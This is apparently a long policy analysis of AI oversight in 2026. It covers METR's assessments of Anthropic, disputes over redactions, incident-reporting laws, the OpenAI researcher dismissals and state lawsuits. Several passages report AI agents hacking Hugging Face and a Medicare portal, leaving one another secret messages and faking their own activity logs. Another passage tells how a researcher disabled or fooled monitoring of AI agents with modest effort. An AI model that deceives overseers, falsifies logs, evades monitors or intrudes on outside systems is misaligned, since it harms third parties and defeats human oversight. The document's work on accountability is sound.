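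METR's overall judgement draws on the other evidence too. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR disclosed that some of the team disagreed. The conclusion is more believable because METR did not start out expecting it. Research usually brings diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so METR thought a marked acceleration would probably need a large increase in something else, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces the opening of METR's report in German.

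Outsiders would have had trouble finding the acceleration, because much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these, Models 2, 3 and 4 in METR's report, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate. The newer internal models make that explanation less plausible. They also raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

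#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added about 80% of the old pace and everything else about 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

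Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, where employees voted with emoji, the average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight. An engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run, and many of the extra experiments may fail.

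Anthropic's models were mostly assisting researchers. METR understood that the models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on their own, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop progress within 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

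### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential details that could help rivals speed up their work.

METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table below lists those gaps alongside what METR published on the same questions.

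| Question | What METR could publish | What METR had to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster are models improving? | The AECI estimate of 1.9, its interval, and an overall judgement of about 2 | Key intermediate measures and more detailed estimates of the acceleration |
| What is causing it? | Faster growth in training compute is not the cause; AI accounts for perhaps 80% | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
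| Will it continue? | METR saw no significant bottleneck within 12 months, but is not confident | Details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |
| What did METR examine? | A summary of the types of data, and the number of interviews | The detailed description of the data |

The redactions affect the first answer least. A statistician can examine the AECI trend, question METR's assumptions and prefer a lower figure. She is much less able to assess the claim that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, because the public version gives no breakdown by stage of training to test it against. She knows that METR changed its mind about bottlenecks several times, but she can't see the details that changed it, so she can't judge whether its latest view is more reliable than the earlier ones.

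Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true of the acceleration, since METR saw much more than it could print and still settled on a figure of about two. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Full publication might therefore have led experts to argue over what the evidence showed.

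Anthropic also limited the assessment by dropping a check that METR had planned. METR was going to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public knows about this only because METR reported it. When a company redacts a finding, the evaluator has already seen it and can refer to it, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what this check would have found.

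This assessment began before Anthropic let METR's embedded team in, and Anthropic could still redact any non-public information. The embedded team's terms limit redactions to narrower categories, which should leave more of the evidence unredacted, but how much depends on how the two sides defined those categories. In October, Anthropic gave "compute or training information" as examples of what it considered commercially sensitive. If the agreed categories include such information, much of the same evidence could be redacted from the embedded team's work. The team could say publicly that it considered the redactions unjustified, though METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

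### The public and private versions of Anthropic's risk reports

On the same day, METR published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. Anthropic had released the public version, which covers the period to 15 July, on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR also read a private version.

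Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less sure of this than before because models had become too good at its best tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report. METR agreed in its review that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

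The disagreement is over whether AI had doubled the speed of research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

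Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". If an estimate of 1.97 is as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is only a little under half. Anthropic had some reason to think its estimate was too high, so "less than two" was defensible as a best guess. It was still misleading, because readers would not have guessed that Anthropic also considered a speed-up of two or more plausible.

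According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Readers learned this almost twelve weeks after the report came out. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR's review may have contributed to that decision, but Anthropic also had newer models to consider and had already said it would publish its own analysis.

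Anthropic did include embarrassing material in the public version, so it was not hiding everything unfavourable. It disclosed, for example, that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors. It may have understated the acceleration to keep the public version simple, or out of caution about revealing how fast it was moving.

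#### Evidence that never enters the report

Comparing the public and private versions of a report helps only if one of them contains the evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the wording was flawed and such questions are hard to answer accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it by itself. The August figures suggest this worry was reasonable.

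The February report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Without visible redactions, readers could easily have assumed that nothing important was missing. A right to comment on redactions should therefore also cover evidence that a company mentions but never includes.

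A company can also change a report while someone is reviewing it. When METR assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it published separate reviews of the 11 February 2026 version and a revision it received on 3 March, and explained how the two reviews differed. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March document, and promised a new review if later changes affected its opinion. Readers could therefore tell which version METR had judged, and Anthropic could not easily use METR's approval of one version to defend another.

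### Access and disclosure in METR's other assessments

#### The 2025 pilot review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* had much milder redactions. In the pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of taking harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full report and the version it planned to publish. METR also saw a draft internal review by an Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its thresholds.

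Anthropic asked METR to comment on its redactions to the report. METR considered their scope, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether Anthropic had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the redacted material affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR's review (2025) found the redactions small and justified on balance. They mostly covered details of how Anthropic trained its models and filtered their training data. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew which claims were incomplete.

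METR also asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. In the final version, Anthropic said it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. The number remained secret, but readers learned what kind of evidence METR had used.

An outsider could follow most of Anthropic's argument in this case, and METR listed its objections by how serious they were. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and 6 significant objections, and the final version had 9 minor and 3 significant. Anthropic dealt with some of the objections during the review, which suggests that it took the review seriously. But the assessment depended on a checklist of facts, and METR could publish only the questions, not Anthropic's answers.

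#### The four-company report

In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* compared Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies might start to operate without permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the project, each company shared its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one.

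The companies could redact claims from the joint report. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That is more reassuring than its November statement that most of the key evidence was missing.

The terms let any company leave before publication, URIBurner reports, and METR would then have treated it as though it had never taken part. METR probably had to offer something like this to get four competitors to join a voluntary pilot. But readers cannot tell whether a fifth company saw its private report and left. The right to leave also strengthened each company's position in talks over redactions, because METR would lose all its findings about any company that left.

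#### Attempts to defeat the companies' monitoring

A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026 trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR still thought current models would find this very hard, because they would have to plan the attack where monitors could read their notes, and the researcher's own notes would have revealed the plan almost immediately.

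METR and Redwood Research later did similar work at OpenAI and again found weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified the fixes. It is sensible to keep the details of a security hole secret while it is open, but once the company has closed it, the evaluator should be able to retry the attack and publish the result, which would give readers more information than the company's assurance.

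#### The August 2026 incident investigation

METR tried to publish as much of its evidence as possible when it investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, reports that METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Without the prompts and code, other researchers could follow the reasoning but not repeat the analysis exactly. Cotra thinks METR got fairly close to letting readers form their own views, and that a careful reader's interpretation would be about as good as hers.

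An account of an attack on another company is also easier to check than a claim about research speed. Hugging Face presumably had its own records of what happened on its systems and could have objected if OpenAI or METR had misdescribed the attack. Nobody outside Anthropic has a separate record of how quickly its algorithms are improving.

| Assessment | What METR could examine | What it withheld or left uncertain | What an outsider could check |
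|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pilot review, October 2025 | Full risk report, internal documents, written answers and interviews | Small technical redactions; answers to the checklist | Most of Anthropic's argument, the place of each redaction, and METR's objections |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and answers from each company | Redacted claims, mostly unimportant to the conclusions; whether any company left | METR's joint findings, but not the private reports |
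| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Transcripts and visits to OpenAI | Prompts and code | METR's published evidence and methods |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data on research, and about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | The published AECI analysis, but little of the evidence on causes and bottlenecks |

These assessments asked different questions, so they do not show that developers became more secretive over time. Anthropic's November redactions were much larger than those of 2025 partly because METR was studying the methods that give the company its lead. METR can explain much of its answer about whether a model might sabotage its developer without describing how to build a better model, but it is much harder to explain why models are improving so quickly without revealing this.

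### The argument over publishing evidence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who was its Responsible Scaling Officer by November, defended the redactions on the day METR published. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He said other developers might then accelerate too, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, but said it was still considering the arguments on both sides.

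His argument is strongest for specific techniques and weaker for broad figures. If Anthropic has found a way to train models with half the computing power, publishing it could help every rival within weeks, including careless ones. If METR had written that Anthropic's algorithms were becoming two to four times as efficient each year, rivals would have learned what was possible and might have tried harder, but they would still have had to work out how to do it. Anthropic had already allowed METR to publish that AI was making research about twice as fast, which also gives rivals some encouragement.

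Six weeks before METR's report, Cotra argued for publishing evidence, starting from what safety standards would need. She argued that outside investigators should spend less time checking companies' existing claims and more time doing their own research, because no company makes public claims covering all the important questions about losing control of AI. She gave three reasons why investigators should then publish as much of the evidence as they can.

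First, companies learn from one another mainly through published work, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. A developer that reads exactly how another monitors its agents can try the method on its own systems. Second, scientists outside the companies could help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than a company's employees from moving faster, so they might choose a different balance between speed and safety. Third, readers could judge the evaluators. A careful investigation and a friendly one can look the same if the evaluator publishes only a verdict.

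McCandlish and Cotra disagree less than it first appears. Both want useful knowledge to reach other developers when it makes AI safer, and Cotra accepts that investigators will have to make some redactions to protect intellectual property. But some evidence is useful to both governments and rivals. An estimate of how far algorithms have improved, for example, helps a government judge how long it has to prepare and helps a rival decide where to invest. For evidence about monitoring or past incidents, Cotra's position seems clearly better, since a rival that copies a good monitoring system makes everyone a little safer. On the causes of faster research, McCandlish has a reasonable argument, but it would be more convincing if someone other than Anthropic had decided which details were dangerous. This time METR reported the company's reasons without endorsing them, whereas in 2025 it explicitly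 agreed with them.

Some people could read the full evidence without helping rivals copy the work. Mowshowitz would accept the redactions if they were needed to get the report, but he thinks Congress should see the complete text and supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. A second evaluator bound by the same secrecy could review METR's 100 pages and publish whether it agreed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. The public would still have to trust the evaluators' judgement, but it could compare two independent opinions of the same evidence.

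## Reporting duties, protection for staff, and penalties

METR's contract entitled it only to what Anthropic agreed to share, but a law can require a developer to report accidents and dangers to a government. California, New York and the European Union have passed such laws, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027.

### What developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley. An analysis for the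 California Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final law also counts serious injuries.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The deadline is 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

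- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can apply before anybody has suffered harm.

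A large developer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek (O'Melveny, another law firm, gives the section numbers). Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but don't face the penalty, so for them the duty is closer to what Ostrom calls a norm. Even for a large company, $1 million is a small sum, less than a hundred-thousandth of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments.

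SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. This gives some legal force to documents that used to be voluntary, but developers still write the commitments and can revise them if they publish their reasons. The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

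New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a shorter deadline. Once it takes effect, a large developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the act closer to California's and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

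The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Its code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines. After its first report, a company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and then a final report within 60 days. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI.

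| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: report a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, if harm is imminent | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| California: summarise catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
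| New York, from January 2027: report a critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act: report a serious incident | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
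| EU code of practice: first report of a serious incident | Same | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | None of its own, but a breach makes it harder to show compliance with the Act |

The European fine is the only one that grows with the company. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe $600 million.

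### Two incidents measured against the deadlines

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, and announced this the next day.

California did not require a report of the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

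The fourth kind of incident is harder to judge. METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs during a test of their hacking ability, not their honesty. Whether their deception showed a "materially" higher catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement, and Snow gave the state's answer 16 days before METR published its findings. A state that must rule on an incident before anyone has investigated it will mostly rely on the developer's description.

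A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would probably have covered the attack. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours any autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, or any critical failure of their controls, that demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

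The second incident took much longer to come out. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The table applies each deadline to both incidents, as if the law had covered them. For the Medicare incident it gives a range, because the deadline depends on which day in August OpenAI learned of it.

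| Deadline | Hugging Face: discovered 20 July, announced 21 July | Medicare portal: discovered in August, reported 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 4 August, met | 16 August to 15 September; met only if OpenAI found out on or after 26 August |
| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 25 July, met | 6 August to 5 September, missed |
| New York, 72 hours | 23 July, met | 4 August to 3 September, missed |

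The comparison is generous to OpenAI in the first case, since a public announcement is not the same as a report that answers a regulator's questions. It may be too harsh in the second, because a company needs time to work out what its agents did. The EU's rules may not have applied to either incident, since they cover models on the European market and at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased.

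These deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to identify its own agents, and at least 44 days in the Medicare case. The deadlines don't cover that delay, so worse monitoring gives a company more time to report. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attacks on third parties, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, so this was a considerable change of position. By then it was already building such monitoring, which the amendment would make its competitors pay for too.

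Even a prompt report might not reach the people it concerns, because the incident rules in these laws do not require a developer to warn the organisation whose systems its model entered, although data protection laws sometimes do. California will publish only an annual, anonymised summary of incidents, starting by January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, argues that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Ziosi's dozen co-authors include people on both sides of the reporting arrangement. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Anthropic trustee.

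### What protects staff who speak

Employees can tell a regulator about incidents that their company has missed or hidden. SB 53 protects staff at frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the summary on CalMatters, they may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They need reasonable grounds for their belief but do not have to prove it.

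An employee whose company punishes her for making a report can sue, and can recover her lawyers' fees if she wins. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This helps employees in the common case where they have both annoyed their managers and broken a minor rule.

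SB 53 protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their own managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem. METR is not on the list, so the law does not protect an engineer who reports the same problem to METR, even if METR is better able to understand it.

Staff who reveal trade secrets when reporting a concern have limited protection. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover disclosures to an outside evaluator. Most of what an AI safety researcher might want to report, such as training a model whose reasoning nobody can read, is legal. California's older whistleblower law covers almost all employees, but it would often not help the researcher either, because it protects reports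 of suspected lawbreaking or unsafe working conditions.

Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November, because US federal law forbids public companies from punishing employees who report suspected fraud on shareholders. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects people who report violations to their employers or the authorities and, in narrower circumstances, to the public.

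An embedded evaluator's contract can protect staff who talk to that evaluator when other protections don't cover them. Anthropic's encouragement to talk to METR probably makes it harder for the company to punish someone for doing so, but it does not create a legal right. At OpenAI, two employees who had worked with METR lost their jobs.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the company's inquiry. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

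The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which the Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That summer, Balesni had been urging AI companies not to build models that do most of their reasoning without writing it down, because investigators rely on the written reasoning to find out why a model misbehaved. He discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face investigation.

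On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

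OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it added that the investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described in their public letter. The company told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. The company says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

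All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says his managers complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In a post quoted by Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he wrote that he believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

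OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had needed the access for earlier work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before. She also says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

Outsiders cannot settle this. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the secret it was trying to protect or risking a lawsuit. But the researchers invited the company to send them its specific concerns in writing, which would have revealed nothing to anyone else. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, says the company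 used a pretext to fire him after he took security concerns to the board. That history is a reason to be suspicious of OpenAI, but it isn't evidence about what these three researchers did.

Both accounts could be partly true. Managers might have enforced a real rule more strictly against people who had become a nuisance. SB 53's burden of proof is meant for such cases, but the researchers contacted METR and Greenblatt, who are not on the law's list of protected recipients. Balesni's conversations with a board member and an executive might qualify, if he had reasonable grounds to think that the new designs posed a specific and substantial danger. Wang's signature on a public letter probably would not qualify.

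The dismissals affect evaluators whatever the reason for them. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the case as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. Apollo's terms provide a clear rule by listing approved employees, though this may not be the kind of rule the researchers had in mind.

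At the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They could ask questions and pass judgement, but they could not make Altman answer because they lacked a congressional committee's power to issue subpoenas.

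### State attorneys general

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about this and created a public nuisance. He called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His office describes the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

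According to press reports, the suit makes claims under nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law. Both are much older than SB 53, and neither requires 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he considers unlawful. The order would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

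He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents counts once, the penalty would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the judge counted every misleading statement that reached a Californian user, it could be very large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on roughly 240,000 deceptive communications at $1,250 each.

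OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic did disclose in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, so his complaint about Bonta's choice of defendant is fair. But it does not address the allegation that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

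The dispute over information is more relevant to accountability. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it engaged constructively. If Bonta is right, he lacks the full explanation that Bovens's definition requires, although, unlike METR, he has the legal power to demand it. A lawsuit gives him stronger means of getting documents, because a judge can punish a party that withholds them. The judgement and the consequences are up to the court and may take years.

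In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named Altman as a defendant (SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). By November at least eight states had sued over harm that ChatGPT had allegedly done to users. A separate coalition of 15 states demanded answers about the Hugging Face breach, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Because these states act independently, a developer cannot escape scrutiny by winning over a single official. That matters in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI account for about half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that the state attracted in 2026, and tax revenue from the boom has helped to turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI through the conditions he attached to its restructuring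 in 2025.

### Federal regulators and the European Commission

An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can obtain an explanation by demanding documents and testimony, but it has published no judgement in this investigation. Its penalties for a first offence are limited because, in most cases of unfair or deceptive conduct, it can seek fines only if a company breaks an order the FTC has already obtained against it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 because the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order.

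The political will may also be missing. In October, the news agency AFP judged that US regulators were unlikely to intervene (*OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, carried by NDTV). An investigation is some evidence against that view, but many FTC investigations end without action.

On paper, the European Commission has all the powers that accountability requires. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, and impose fines. But by late 2026 it had been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for only a few months, and it does not appear to have announced such a fine against a frontier developer. It is weakest at getting developers to explain what they do, because it depends heavily on companies to report what happens inside them, and its authority over a model that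 a Californian company uses only in its own laboratory is uncertain.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

A promise to a government becomes enforceable if a statute requires it, a regulator turns it into an order, or the parties put it in a contract that a court can enforce. None of these applies to the accord. Congress did not pass it, no agency is responsible for fining companies that break it, and it gives nobody a right to sue. Trump said that he would appoint someone to oversee it, but a company could ignore that person's questions without breaking the accord. The accord also has no penalties, which Ostrom's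 grammar calls the "or else".

The accord could still have indirect legal effects. The FTC and state attorneys general can sue a company that deceives the public, and Bonta's case already makes such a claim about OpenAI's safety assurances. A company that announced an independent auditor and never hired one might face a similar claim. Proving that a company lacked adequate "internal controls" would be much harder because the accord does not define them.

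On 4 September, Wiener and two other state legislators had made a more demanding request. They asked the leading developers to negotiate a common framework for slowing down, with third parties verifying compliance, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). That pact would also have been voluntary, but with independent verification each company could have learned whether its rivals were keeping their promises, which Anthropic says it needs to know before it can safely slow down.

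### Boards and investors

A board can act faster than any outside forum. OpenAI's directors could question Altman tomorrow, read any document and replace him. But they lack independence from the people they are judging, given how much the Foundation's and the Group's boards overlapped at the time of the restructuring.

The three researchers addressed their letter to board members and the safety and security committee, among others. OpenAI's research leaders gave the public reply. The committee may have examined the dismissals in private, but it is not publicly known to have questioned the managers responsible or reached its own conclusion. The same committee is supposed to settle Transluce's disputes with OpenAI, so its handling of the dismissals matters beyond the three researchers' careers.

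Investors can sell their shares, refuse to provide more money or sue over false statements. At Anthropic, those who bought Class A shares in the offering can also question executives in public, but they cannot outvote the founders. Investors mostly judge the company's value. They might punish an accident that threatened Anthropic's revenue faster than any regulator would, but they would have little financial reason to object to a dangerous decision that made money and harmed people who own no shares.

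## Where standard institutional analysis falls short

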